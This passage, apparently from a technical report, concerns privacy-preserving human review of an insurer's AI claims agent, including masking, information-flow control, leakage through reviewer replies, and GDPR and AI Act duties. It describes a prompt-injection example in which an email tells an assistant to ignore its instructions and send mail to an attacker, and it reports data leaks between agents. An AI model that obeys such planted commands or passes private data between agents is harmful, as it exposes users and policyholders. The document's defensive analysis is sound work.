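The rule is hardest to apply to yes-or-no facts. If two people have a combined total of 2 for "has depression", both have it. Any total could reveal everyone in the group like this, so a database that ruled out every possible breach could never release a total. Shmatikov gives this as a reason to consider the actual values, but refusals that depend on those values can reveal information. An insurer may have to accept a small risk or stop offering such totals.

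Other researchers have built on the idea. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* represents a reader's beliefs as probabilities and checks each request against every possible secret. Doing this exactly becomes impractical with many possibilities and a long series of complex questions. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes a method for mixed requests, including sums, maximums and minimums.

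### When the price gives away the value

A risk meter can leak information about hidden data, just as a refusal can. Before the reviewer clicks to open a field, MiNDFIRL shows the privacy risk of opening it, which depends on how rare the hidden value is. The possibility of a leak is an inference from the risk formula and the way the meter works; the studies did not test whether people could exploit it.

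In records 1 and 2, both names are masked, and the reviewer can see only that the last letters differ. Pointing at one name shows that opening it would add 1/432 to the score, and pointing at the other shows 1/144, so the second name must be rarer. A reviewer who knows that the data contain three Marys and one Mark can then identify Mark without opening a single character, and the score is still 0.

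With more records, the exposure score for a hidden name reveals roughly how many people share it. If nothing else in the row is open, a surname shared by seven policyholders scores a seventh as high as a unique surname of the same length. Someone looking for a neighbour with an unusual name could point at one claim after another and open only those with high scores. A bar is harder to read precisely than a number, so showing the score as a bar limits the leak but doesn't remove it.

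MiNDFIRL's icons already show reviewers how common a name is, on four levels from unique to highly common, because two records that share a rare name are more likely to concern the same person. The meter adds a finer measurement that the reviewer doesn't need for the decision.

The remedy for refusals works here too. The exporter can set risk scores without using the hidden value, for example by giving every surname the same score. It can still calculate the true score and keep it in a log that the reviewer can't see. The budget must also use the fixed scores. Otherwise, a reviewer with little budget left could tell that a name was rare because the exporter refused to reveal it. Fixed scores measure risk less accurately, but Kum and colleagues consider the exact formula less important than a meter people can understand.

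### From matching records to judging an agent's work

The finding most likely to carry over is that people can judge many mismatches, such as swapped digits or a wrong payee, from marks plus a few opened characters. A payment for an excluded treatment is not a mismatch, because the exporter has no second version of the diagnosis to compare. The reviewer has to open the diagnosis or rely on a separate check of the policy.

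Marks are also only as reliable as the records they compare. The exporter therefore has to read the amount directly from the invoice. If it used the agent's reading instead, an amount that the agent misread and then paid would get a tick.

People in the studies had good reason to look closely because they were judging hard cases that the researchers had constructed or a program could not settle. Most claims in an insurer's queue will be correct, and reviewers who rarely find an error may stop opening fields. The participants in the 2019 experiment had a median age of 22 and had just completed a tutorial that told them to open only what they needed. Their restraint over 36 pairs is weak evidence of a reviewer's habits after a year of claims.

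KAPR would need changes, because it measures only how easily a reader could identify someone. MiNDFIRL doesn't have to measure attribute disclosure because it keeps diagnoses off the screen. But a reviewer checking a claim may have to open the diagnosis, which does little harm while the name is masked but a lot once the name is visible. The exporter could assign a higher risk score to opening both fields than to opening each alone, provided that the increase doesn't depend on the hidden values.

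*Multi-Layer Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage with Clerical Review based on gradual information disclosure* (Rohde, Christen and colleagues, 2024) points out that masks like MiNDFIRL's only affect the display, and that the institution doing the review still receives the full data. This matters little if an insurer's own staff review claims, since the insurer already has the data. If an outside company reviews them, the insurer should run the exporter itself and send only the data each reviewer opens.

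Rohde and colleagues go further by releasing data in stages. The data owners first send only encoded records, which a program compares. For uncertain pairs, they send a separate code for each field, with a new key for each pair so that nobody can spot common names by how often a code recurs. A person sees a masked pair only if this second step fails, and the owners can limit what they release for each record. The system also allows for wrong answers from reviewers, who work with limited information. An insurer that used reviewers' verdicts to train its agent would need a similar precaution.

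Disclosure budgets could be more useful for oversight than their mixed results in the experiment suggest, because they limit how much someone can see with a stolen account. Suppose a reviewer's account gives access to 13,200 claims but can open only 20 diagnoses a day. A thief who used it for one day would see at most 20 diagnoses, as long as the server enforced the limit. Because the tight budget in the experiment caused errors, the insurer should set the limit well above what an honest reviewer normally needs. Reviewers who reach it should be able to ask a manager for more, as Kum and colleagues also suggest, so that the budget doesn't force them to decide a claim they haven't been able to check.

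## What the agent can learn from the review

Some decisions require the reviewer to see a diagnosis or a second policyholder's record. The reviewer's reply can then reveal those facts to the agent, even if the insurer had deliberately withheld them from it. Showing the reviewer less reduces the risk of a leak but can't eliminate it, so the insurer also has to control what the reviewer sends back.

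### Why the agent has less data than the reviewer

An agent settling one claim doesn't need other customers' records, and it might mistake one for the claimant's or quote it in a letter. Notes about suspected fraud could help the agent judge a claim, but it also writes to claimants, and a careless sentence could alert someone under investigation. When passwords or card numbers are needed, a person or a separate program can enter them without the agent reading them.

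Outsiders can also manipulate an agent through the text it reads. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that summarises a user's recent e-mails. One e-mail contains a command to ignore the assistant's instructions and send the top message in the mailbox to an attacker. *AgentSecBench* (2026) explains that such a prompt injection can work because the model processes trusted instructions and outside text as a single sequence. A claims agent reads e-mails and invoices from strangers all day, but nobody can trick it into revealing data it never received.

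### Routes from the reviewer to the agent

Agents that use a web browser often see it through screenshots. If the reviewer opens a fraud file in a browser window shared with the agent, the agent's next screenshot may show the file.

Information more commonly reaches the agent through a typed correction or reason for rejection. This text can contain anything the reviewer knows, and a helpful reviewer will tend to explain too much.

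If a reviewer's note is stored but never shown to the agent, it may have no effect until the company trains the agent's next version on it. According to *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's help page for a product it has since withdrawn, the training data could include screenshots as well as text, depending on the user's settings. OpenAI deletes a chat's screenshots within 90 days of the user deleting the chat, but that doesn't undo any training already done on them.

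### Non-interference and declassification

The strictest rule for all these routes is *non-interference*, which means that hidden data never affect what the agent receives. Let a be the data the agent is allowed to have, h the data hidden from it, and R(a, h) everything it receives from the review. Non-interference requires R(a, h) = R(a, h′) for every a, h and h′.

A review of the swapped digits can meet this rule. The agent already has both the invoice and the proposed payment, so a reviewer who has seen nothing else can write "you proposed €1,420 on an invoice for €1,240" without revealing a hidden fact. The insurer can let reviewers write freely whenever their display contains only data the agent already has.

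A review of the payee can't satisfy non-interference if the account number on file is hidden from the agent. The reviewer should approve if that number matches the proposed account and reject if it doesn't, so the right verdict depends on the hidden number. Under non-interference, the reviewer would have to give the same verdict in both cases, which would make the review pointless. The same conflict arose when differential privacy was applied to a single claim.

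The insurer therefore needs *declassification*, a stated exception that allows specific hidden information to be released. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a standard way to classify these exceptions by what information may be released, who may release it, where, and when. For the insurance claim, the exception could allow the assigned reviewer to send one verdict from a fixed list, through the approval form, after the review ends. Everything else on the reviewer's screen would stay hidden from the agent.

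### Counting bits

The size of such an exception can be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. If the reviewer picks one of n fixed messages, the agent learns at most log₂ n bits about the hidden data. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) puts essentially the same limit on what a manipulated model can leak in one message.

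A choice between "approve" and "reject" carries at most one bit per case, and a choice among eight reason codes carries at most three. Adding "approve" as a ninth option raises the limit to about 3.2. The average is lower when most claims are correct. If reviewers reject 2% of claims, an approve-or-reject verdict carries about 0.14 bits per claim.

A free-text note has no useful limit on how much information it can carry. *L3M* (2026) considers a private agent that sends messages to another agent with internet access, and calculates that a message of k bytes can carry at most 8k bits. A 500-character note in plain English can therefore carry up to 4,000 bits. Singling out one of 100,000 policyholders takes about 17 bits, and a 16-digit card number takes at most about 53, so even a very short note has room for both.

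*L3M* also points out that the length, number and timing of messages have to be fixed or counted. If reviewers spend twenty minutes on claims with a fraud note and one minute on the rest, the delay reveals the note whatever the verdict is. The exporter can prevent this by releasing verdicts in batches at set times. If a claim goes back and forth five times, even plain yes-or-no replies can give the agent five bits, so the insurer could hand a claim to a person after a second rejection.

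The number of bits measures how much information reaches the agent, not how harmful it is. A code for "suspected fraud" fits within the three bits but reveals what the insurer wants to hide. Verdicts that are harmless individually can also reveal information together. If the insurer is secretly investigating a clinic and reviewers reject 40 of its claims in a row, an agent with a memory could infer that the clinic is under suspicion. The insurer therefore has to check what each code implies, as well as how many codes there are.

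### Three replies to the wrong payee

Suppose the patient is named Anna Schmidt and the agent is about to pay a different policyholder with the same name. The table compares three replies from the reviewer.

| Reply | What the agent learns | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| "Rejected" | something is wrong with the claim | 1 bit |
| "Rejected: payee mismatch" | the account is not the patient's | 3.2 bits, with eight codes and "approve" |
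| "Account belongs to the other Anna Schmidt, born 1952, Hamburg." | also that a second Anna Schmidt is insured, her birth year and her city | 496 bits, for 62 characters |

The note exposes a woman who has nothing to do with the claim, and the agent might repeat her details in an e-mail explaining the delay to the patient. The woman's birth year and city also don't help the agent correct the payment, because they don't identify the patient's account.

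The note contains one useful fact that the code lacks: the agent confused two people with the same name. A more specific code, such as "payee has same name as patient", would lead the agent to search by policy number instead. It would reveal that a policyholder shares the patient's name, but not which one.

### Placeholders filled in outside the agent

The agent can use a value it can't see if it works with a placeholder. Costa and colleagues built this into FIDES, a system from Microsoft:

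1. A tool returns a value that the model should not read.
2. FIDES stores the value and gives the model only a name for it.
3. The model uses that name in its next request to a tool.
4. FIDES replaces the name with the real value just before the tool runs.

The option to pay "the account on file", suggested earlier for reviewers' corrections, works the same way.

Placeholders are enough when the agent only has to pass a value along. If its next step depends on the value, it has to learn something about it. For these cases, FIDES can have a second model, which has no tools, read the hidden value and answer in a restricted form. It ranks the forms by how much information they can carry, from yes or no, to a choice from a fixed list, to free text. A rule can then accept a yes-or-no answer from a source whose free text it would block. A reviewer's verdict, reason code and note can be ranked in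 the same order.

### Typing secrets where the agent can't see them

A person can briefly take over from the agent to enter a password. OpenAI currently offers this in ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs websites on a remote computer. At launch, the browser accepted no passwords, according to an earlier version of OpenAI's help page. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI added a sign-in form on 25 August 2026.

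According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT now pauses at a supported sign-in page so the user can fill in a separate form. The username and password go directly to the remote browser. The model can't see them, and ChatGPT doesn't store them. Before the form appears, another model checks the request for signs of phishing.

The form protects the password but not the data in the account. The browser stays signed in until the session expires, and ChatGPT can use the account for later tasks. If a reviewer signed in to the insurer's fraud system this way, the agent could read every note the reviewer can. The insurer should give the agent its own account with narrower access. Participants in a hackathon organised by OpenAI (2026) proposed that an agent should retrieve only data its user is authorised to see. That limit is sensible for ordinary users but too broad when the user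 is a reviewer with wider access than the agent should have.

Users can also take control of the whole cloud browser, for example when ChatGPT gets stuck. OpenAI doesn't state on its current page whether ChatGPT captures the screen during that time. It said that the withdrawn ChatGPT agent took no screenshots while the user was in control, but an insurer should not assume that this still applies.

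### Labels that follow the data

Placeholders and sign-in forms protect values that somebody has chosen in advance. Information-flow control covers more because it labels every piece of data and checks the labels before each action. In FIDES, a label can list who may read something, and a text made from two sources is open only to readers allowed to see both. If the agent and the reviewer may read a claim, but only the reviewer may read the fraud note, the agent may not read a summary of the two.

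A program can't tell which facts on the screen influenced a reviewer's typed note, so the safe choice is to give the note the most restrictive label of anything the reviewer has opened. Most notes would then never reach the agent, and a verdict would reach it only through declassification.

FIDES doesn't enforce full non-interference, because Costa and colleagues judged that doing so would in effect ban any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret. It blocks the direct copying of secrets, but an observer may still infer something from the agent's choice of actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a form of non-interference for every agent written in its own programming language. The guarantee applies to probabilities, because language models respond partly at random, and it doesn't cover what an observer learns from whether a program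 finishes.

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, is stricter than FIDES about planning. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL's plan can't depend on data that arrives while the agent is working, whereas FIDES can look at hidden data and accept tighter restrictions afterwards. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL writes its plans in a subset of Python, and that features of that language make it hard to give strong guarantees about information flow.

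### What labels cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging applications. They used GPT-4o, now an old model. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
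| Label checks only | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

In a separate test with planted instructions, 152 attacks succeeded against the agent without checks and none against the agents with checks. Hiding data in placeholders recovered some of the lost tasks in every category except travel, where GPT-4o handled the placeholders badly. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

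These figures only roughly indicate how much is lost by keeping a reviewer's knowledge from an agent, because the tests hid untrusted data, which might contain planted instructions, rather than confidential data.

Kolluri and colleagues, also mostly at Microsoft, built a successor called Prudentia, which shows the model the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. With the model o3-mini and no human approvals, Prudentia completed 59.1% of the tasks, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that needs approval for every consequential action. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%) but needed about half as many approvals.

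Labels also tend to spread, because everything an agent writes after reading something secret carries the same restriction. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this in networks of agents, without running any language models. Confining sensitive tools to a few agents slowed the spread. Using more agents also slowed it, but the number of connections to monitor could then grow with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement stopped the spread completely, so they concluded that such systems also need declassification.

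Somebody then has to decide what to declassify. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate model call compares the proposed text with the protected records and releases it only if the two are unrelated. *Agent libOS* lets such classifiers block a release or refer it to someone else, but never approve one. That is the better rule for reviewers' notes, because a wrong approval leaks data, which is worse than the time a colleague loses to a wrong refusal.

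Kolluri and colleagues left general declassification out of Prudentia and preferred to ask a person about each action, because whether a release is appropriate depends so much on the situation. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) similarly ties each approval to one exact action and leaves the labels unchanged. If a reviewer approved a payment under this rule, the agent could make that payment but would not gain access to the file behind it.

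### How data spreads between agents

A system that looks like one agent often contains several. Allianz's Project Nemo uses seven, so a note sent to one could reach the other six. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured how readily agents pass data to each other. They ran 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and business on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and obtained 4,979 usable runs. A typical scenario contained 29 private fields, but the task required only three. The researchers counted any other field as a leak, even if it never left the system.

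| Where the data appeared | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final output of a single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output of two agents working together | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| The two agents' shared memory | 46.7% |

In 41.7% of all runs, the two agents' final output was clean but their messages or memory contained a leak. A check of the output would miss these runs, which make up about 61% of the runs with a leak somewhere. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe the 41.7% as the share of violations that such a check would miss, but that percentage also counts runs without leaks in its total.

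The typical leak rate is uncertain. Without an attacker, messages leaked in 69.3% of the main runs but in only 28% to 35% of a smaller set of tests on four common agent frameworks. No human reviewer took part, so the study doesn't show how often reviewers reveal data. It does suggest that an insurer should expect an agent to repeat what a reviewer tells it.

Filters on the final output don't solve this. In one test, a filter cut leaks in the output from 48% to 1% but left internal leaks at 31%. A search for fixed patterns would miss about four in five of the leaks the researchers classified, because they were paraphrases, such as a mention of diabetes treatment instead of the diagnosis code.

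The researchers then applied the same kind of filter to messages and memory in 120 scenarios. Internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. In 50 other scenarios, a complete ban on sharing sensitive data between agents reduced task success to between 35% and 65%. Agents need some of each other's data, so the filter has to allow the fields that a task requires.

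### What a short verdict costs

Returning only "rejected" protects the most data but doesn't tell the agent what to fix. The invented claim could have a wrong amount, a wrong payee or an excluded treatment. If the agent rechecks these one at a time in random order, it needs two attempts on average to find the error, compared with one if it receives a reason code. It may also change something that was right. Each failed attempt sends the claim back to a reviewer, who may have to open the file again, so withholding the reason from the agent can expose more data to reviewers.

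Automatic checks provide some indirect evidence of this problem. Kolluri and colleagues found that in most failed runs, the agent kept trying actions that the rules had blocked. A fuller explanation might not have helped those agents, but APPA's designers saw bare refusals as a problem and replaced them with a list of permitted ways forward. APPA's task success rate ranged from 64.2% to 91% across two benchmarks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

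A claims agent reads strangers' e-mails and writes to customers, so an insurer has little reason to trust it enough to show it reviewers' full notes. One could still argue for full notes, since the agent belongs to the company and works under its controls, and notes can describe errors that have no code. El Yagoubi and colleagues accept that sharing too much internally may be tolerable if a company fully trusts its agents and secures their logs.

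The insurer can keep the notes but send them to people instead of the agent. The approval form would have a reason code for the agent and a text box for engineers. The text would be stored where the agent can't read it or be trained on it. An "other" code would pass the claim to a colleague, and if reviewers often used it for the same problem, the insurer could add a new code.

If the agent chose the wrong payee, the reviewer would select "payee mismatch" and "pay the account on file", and the payment system would send the money to that account. The agent would learn little from this and might confuse the next two people who share a name. But an engineer who reads twenty such notes can change the agent to look up policyholders by policy number, which prevents the error without giving the agent anyone's personal data.

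## Deciding how much to show

An insurer can combine suppression, ranges, comparison results and on-demand disclosure into many possible displays. The law limits the choice, because some rules restrict what a reviewer may see and others require the reviewer to see enough.

### Duties that pull in opposite directions

Article 5 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for their purpose. This principle, called data minimisation, applies to oversight displays as it does to any other use of personal data. In the US, the "minimum necessary" rule for health data requires health insurers to identify which staff need access to which kinds of data. They may use a complete medical record only if they can justify needing all of it.

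Other rules require effective review. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Most exceptions come with a right to human intervention. An insurer's refusal to pay for expensive treatment may well be such a decision, and adding a person who clicks "approve" doesn't necessarily change that. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, argues that a decision is in effect automated if the person accepts it mainly because a system produced it. The paper offers practical advice, not a legal interpretation.

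Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but doesn't mention settling claims, so Article 14 may not apply to the agent in the invented claim.

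None of these laws specifies which fields to show. According to a legal summary in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, the AI Act contains few technical design requirements. It leaves developers to choose suitable measures and requires companies that use the systems to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Technical standards are supposed to add detail, but according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only one had appeared, on quality management.

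The GDPR may also change. The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October that member states had agreed on their negotiating position on simplifying the regulation. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the current definition of personal data. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) lists four conditions for effective oversight: a way to intervene, the information needed to evaluate the system's decisions, the authority to override them, and intentions that fit the role. It also warns against putting too much information on the screen. In *Human review*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, tells companies to give reviewers a manageable caseload and to log why reviewers override the AI. Neither regulator explains how to find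 the right amount of information to show.

### Does data minimisation defeat oversight?

Some of these duties may seem impossible to satisfy together. The argument runs as follows:

1. Data minimisation forbids showing a reviewer any field that the review doesn't need.
2. Nobody knows before a review which field will reveal an error.
3. In almost every claim, any given field reveals no error, so nobody can show in advance that the review needs it.
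4. A reviewer can't catch an error without the field that reveals it.
5. A company that minimises data will therefore hide fields its reviewers need, and errors will pass.

The mistake is in step 3, which treats a field as unnecessary because it usually reveals nothing. The invoice total reveals no error in most claims, but without it a reviewer can't check any payment. Whether a field is necessary depends on the purpose of the review, which is to find errors. Article 5 also requires data to be adequate, so it doesn't support hiding what the reviewer needs to find them.

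The European Union regulation already applies this reasoning to another kind of check, testing AI systems for bias. It lets companies use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. Testing for ethnic discrimination requires people's ethnic origin, even if the system doesn't need it for its ordinary work. The permission comes with strict safeguards and covers only bias, so it doesn't authorise a claims display.

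If the purpose of review is to find any possible error, every field becomes necessary and minimisation no longer limits anything, so the insurer has to define the purpose more narrowly. In the ordinary queue, reviewers check for a list of known errors, which a few fields can reveal. A random sample is reviewed to find errors that nobody has listed, which justifies showing the complete file, but only for a few claims and to a few people.

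A field is also unnecessary if something less revealing would work as well. If "treatment covered: no" settles a claim, the reviewer doesn't need the diagnosis. It is harder to choose between a display that exposes less data and one that helps reviewers catch slightly more errors.

### A cost model

An insurer can compare two such displays by estimating what each costs per claim:

cost = p × (1 − h) × L + (1 − p) × f × F + X

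Here p is the share of claims with an error, h is the hit rate (the share of errors that reviewers catch), and L is the cost of each missed error. Reviewers wrongly stop a share f of correct claims, and each of these false alarms costs F. X is the cost of exposure per claim.

In this invented example, 2% of claims contain an error and each missed error costs €1,000. Reviewers catch 85% of errors with a fuller display and 75% with a sparser one. Missed errors therefore cost 0.02 × 0.15 × €1,000 = €3 per claim with the fuller display and 0.02 × 0.25 × €1,000 = €5 with the sparser one. The fuller display saves €2 per claim, so it is worth using only if the extra data exposure costs less than €2 per claim.

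False alarms and reading time can reduce that saving. Suppose the fuller display shows reviewers more details that look odd, so they stop 5% of correct claims instead of 4%. If each false alarm costs €20, that adds about €0.20 per claim. Another 30 seconds of reading, at €36 an hour, adds €0.30 per claim. The saving falls to about €1.50 per claim.

The next table leaves out these smaller costs and assumes that the extra exposure costs €1 per claim. Each row changes one figure in the example.

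| Change | Saving from the fuller display, per claim | Better display |
|---|---|---|
| None | €2.00 | fuller |
| A missed error costs €20,000 | €40.00 | fuller |
| A missed error costs €180 | €0.36 | sparser |
| Only 0.2% of claims contain an error | €0.20 | sparser |
| The sparser display catches 84% of errors | €0.20 | sparser |

If a missed error costs €500 and the other figures stay the same, the sparser display becomes the better choice. An insurer could therefore use the sparser display for small claims and the fuller one for large claims. As the last row shows, the fuller display loses most of its advantage if a comparison result raises the sparser display's hit rate to 84%.

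The calculation is more useful when done one field at a time, because each field helps reviewers catch only some errors. Suppose 0.1% of claims are for excluded treatments, which cost €1,000 each if paid, and reviewers catch 80% of these claims when they see the diagnosis and none otherwise. Showing the diagnosis then saves an average of €0.80 per claim. If an automatic policy check already catches 70%, and showing the diagnosis raises the total to 80%, the added saving is €0.10 per claim.

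Hit rates can also change with the error rate. The EDPS notes that people become less vigilant when errors are rare. An insurer whose agent improves should therefore measure its reviewers' hit rate again before putting the new error rate into the formula.

### Can exposure be priced?

X is the least certain figure in the model. An insurer could estimate it from the expected harm. Suppose one in 100,000 displayed diagnoses leads to harm worth €50,000, such as a lost job. Exposure then costs €0.50 per claim. But if the true probability could be ten times higher or lower, the cost could range from €0.05 to €5. The fuller display in the example is clearly worth using at €0.05 but clearly not at €5.

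Even a precise figure would leave a question of fairness, because the insurer saves the €2 while the patient's data is exposed. An insurer that counts only its own fines and lawsuits will set X too low, since most exposure never leads to either. Some people would also object to the calculation itself, arguing that a company has no right to trade someone's privacy for a small saving. The law partly supports this objection, because a company can't justify unnecessary exposure by showing that it costs little.

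An insurer that won't put a price on exposure still implies one when it chooses a display. If it picks the sparser display in the first example, it is acting as if the extra exposure costs at least €2 per claim.

The insurer can make the choice clearer by not putting a price on data exposure. The fuller display catches two more errors in every 1,000 claims, so it exposes extra data about 500 people for each additional €1,000 error it catches. Managers, privacy staff and policyholders can discuss that trade-off directly. The EDPS recommends giving the people affected by such systems a say in their design, and policyholders may see the trade-off differently from the insurer.

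Another option is to set a limit on exposure and choose the display within that limit that lets reviewers catch the most errors. The insurer still has to judge where to set the limit, but it can do so before it knows how much money a particular field would save. The cost model is then most useful for ruling out displays that expose more and save almost nothing.

### One design for the insurance claim

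The methods work better together because each can compensate for another's weakness. The table shows one design for the invented insurer that combines them.

| Stage | What the reader sees | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Default view | the invoice total and proposed payment with currencies; results of checks on the invoice, payee, cover and earlier payments; pseudonyms for the patient, payee and doctor | every claim outside the sample |
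| Request | the diagnosis and policy terms, or the parts of two names or birth dates that differ | the reviewer gives a reason and stays within a budget |
| Escalation | the complete file, shown to a senior reviewer | an unresolved request, suspected fraud, a second rejection or a payment above €10,000 |
| Full review | the complete file, shown to a separate team | a random 1% of claims, before payment |

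The reviewer first compares the amounts and reads the check results. The agent's explanation appears only after the reviewer has given an initial answer. The reviewer replies to the agent with a reason code, while any free text goes to engineers.

If two digits in an amount have been swapped, the reviewer sees €1,240 beside €1,420 and selects "pay the invoiced amount". If the money is about to go to the wrong policyholder, the display shows a failed account check and different pseudonyms for the patient and payee. If an eyelid operation might be cosmetic, the display shows "treatment covered: unclear", so the reviewer opens the diagnosis. An error that none of the checks covers may still turn up in the sample.

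The exposure points from the field minimization example give a rough idea of the benefit. The invoice total, account check and cover check come to 4 points. Suppose reviewers open the diagnosis (8 points) in 10% of claims, 2% of claims go to a senior reviewer who sees the complete file (25 points), and 1% go to the sampling team instead of the ordinary queue. The average is then about 5.5 points per claim, compared with 25 if reviewers always saw the complete file. This leaves out the pseudonyms and additional checks, which would add a little.

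A reviewer can't prevent a payment that has already gone out, so timing is important. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) looked for safeguards in 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Forty clearly described how agents use tools and 37 described monitoring traces, but only six made clear where a person or rule could stop an action. Two clearly described how to recover from a wrong action, and one how to challenge it. Companies may have safeguards that they don't publish, and Shi and DiFranzo chose unusually detailed documents.

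Shi and DiFranzo recommend a separate view for each kind of reader, all linked to the same action and underlying record. An engineer needs to see the agent's steps, while an auditor needs to know who authorised the payment and under which rules. If money reaches the wrong Anna Schmidt, she needs to know which payment involved her, who is responsible and how to have it corrected, but she doesn't need the patient's diagnosis.

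The EDPS also points out two limits of random sampling: reviewers usually see sampled decisions only after they have taken effect, and errors in other cases may go unnoticed. The insurer can solve the first problem by holding sampled claims until someone has checked them. To catch more errors, it could sample more often where the agent is less reliable, such as with handwritten invoices, but it must then adjust for the uneven sampling when it estimates the overall error rate.

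The main objection to this design is its complexity. Every check and stage adds software that can fail, and a reviewer still has to become suspicious before making a request. An insurer with 20 claims a day might do better with one carefully chosen reviewer who sees the complete file on a secure computer. The four stages make more sense for an insurer with thousands of claims and many reviewers, where small amounts of unnecessary exposure add up.

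### Controls on several agents

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), written for the Australian government, provides a framework for deciding which safeguards an organisation can impose. The framework distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs all the agents, systems in which several organisations share rules, and open environments with no central authority.

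Reid and colleagues give an internal claims system as one example of control by a single organisation. The insurer can log every agent's actions, limit each agent's data and stop any agent. But if its agent exchanges messages with a clinic's billing agent, the insurer can't inspect the clinic's logs or take back a diagnosis that its agent has sent. For such exchanges, Reid and colleagues suggest using placeholders, as FIDES does, and filling in only the fields that the recipient is allowed to receive.

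The framework sorts safeguards by what they do. Prevention controls make a failure less likely, and recovery controls limit its damage. Assurance activities test whether the controls work, while foundational controls, such as logs, support all the others. In the insurance design, comparison results are a prevention control, the power to reverse a payment would be a recovery control, and planted errors are an assurance activity.

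Reid and colleagues also treat reviewers' time as a limit on the whole system. They recommend setting a maximum workload and tracking signs of strain, such as the time spent per case and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. When the workload exceeds the limit, the company should slow the system, pause less important agents or add reviewers. At 60 claims in an eight-hour day, a reviewer has eight minutes for each claim, including any requests. Reviewers without enough time may approve claims without opening anything, and the low access recorded in the log could be mistaken for good privacy.

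Pressure from managers can have the same effect. The EDPS describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but many passed them on without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume. An insurer that scolds reviewers for opening too many fields could similarly teach them not to look at the data.

### The Five Safes

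Statistical offices also protect data by controlling who can read it and where. Felix Ritchie devised the Five Safes at the UK's Office for National Statistics in the winter of 2002–03. The framework consists of five questions about how to give researchers secure access to confidential data, and an insurer can adapt them for its reviewers.

| Part | Question | Example for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
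| Projects | Is this use of the data appropriate? | reviewing payments, but not marketing |
| People | Will the readers use the data properly? | trained reviewers who receive no claims from their own region |
| Settings | Does the place prevent misuse? | secure computers, with no personal phones in the room |
| Data | What do the data themselves reveal? | masks, pseudonyms and comparison results |
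| Outputs | Does what leaves the setting reveal anything? | reason codes for the agent instead of free text |

Each part is a matter of degree, and stricter control in one can make up for looser control in another. A reviewer working from home could photograph the screen or type details into a chatbot, so the insurer should hide more from that reviewer than from one in a secure room. In this adaptation, the question about outputs covers the reviewer's replies to the agent and any reports they write.

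Ritchie argued for deciding on projects, people and settings before deciding how much to alter the data. That order suits researchers, who often need detailed records. It protects less well against someone who steals a reviewer's password, because the thief has had no training and signed no contract. Masks and a disclosure budget still limit what the thief can see, so the insurer shouldn't weaken them just because it trusts its staff.

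Critics object that the framework treats disclosure risk as fixed. This is a serious weakness for an oversight display, because a reviewer learns more with every claim. The insurer therefore has to ask the five questions again as reviewers' access grows, or when new tools make it easier to identify people.

### Dividing a claim between reviewers

An insurer can also split the data so that nobody sees both a patient's identity and their diagnosis. One reviewer compares the amounts. A second checks the diagnosis against the policy without seeing a name, and a third resolves doubts about the payee without seeing the diagnosis. The exporter gives each reviewer a different case number for the same claim, so they can't easily combine what they know.

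Showing each reviewer only some of the fields can hide errors that only a combination of fields reveals. A claim for maternity care may look fine to the person checking the policy, and a birth date in 1948 may look fine to the person checking identities. Only someone who sees both will notice the problem. The exporter can check for known combinations, but the insurer still needs people who read complete files to find others.

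By contrast, the four-eyes principle has two people judge the same case. According to the EDPS, they can work one after the other or separately at the same time, and separate judgements reduce the first person's influence on the second. If each reviewer catches 75% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss about 6% of errors (0.25 × 0.25). In the cost example, this would save €3.75 per claim before counting the second person's time and the additional data exposure.

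The actual benefit is likely to be smaller because two reviewers often miss the same things, as two sets of automatic checks do. The insurer could use double review only for large payments and divide the data when a diagnosis is especially sensitive.

### Testing the display

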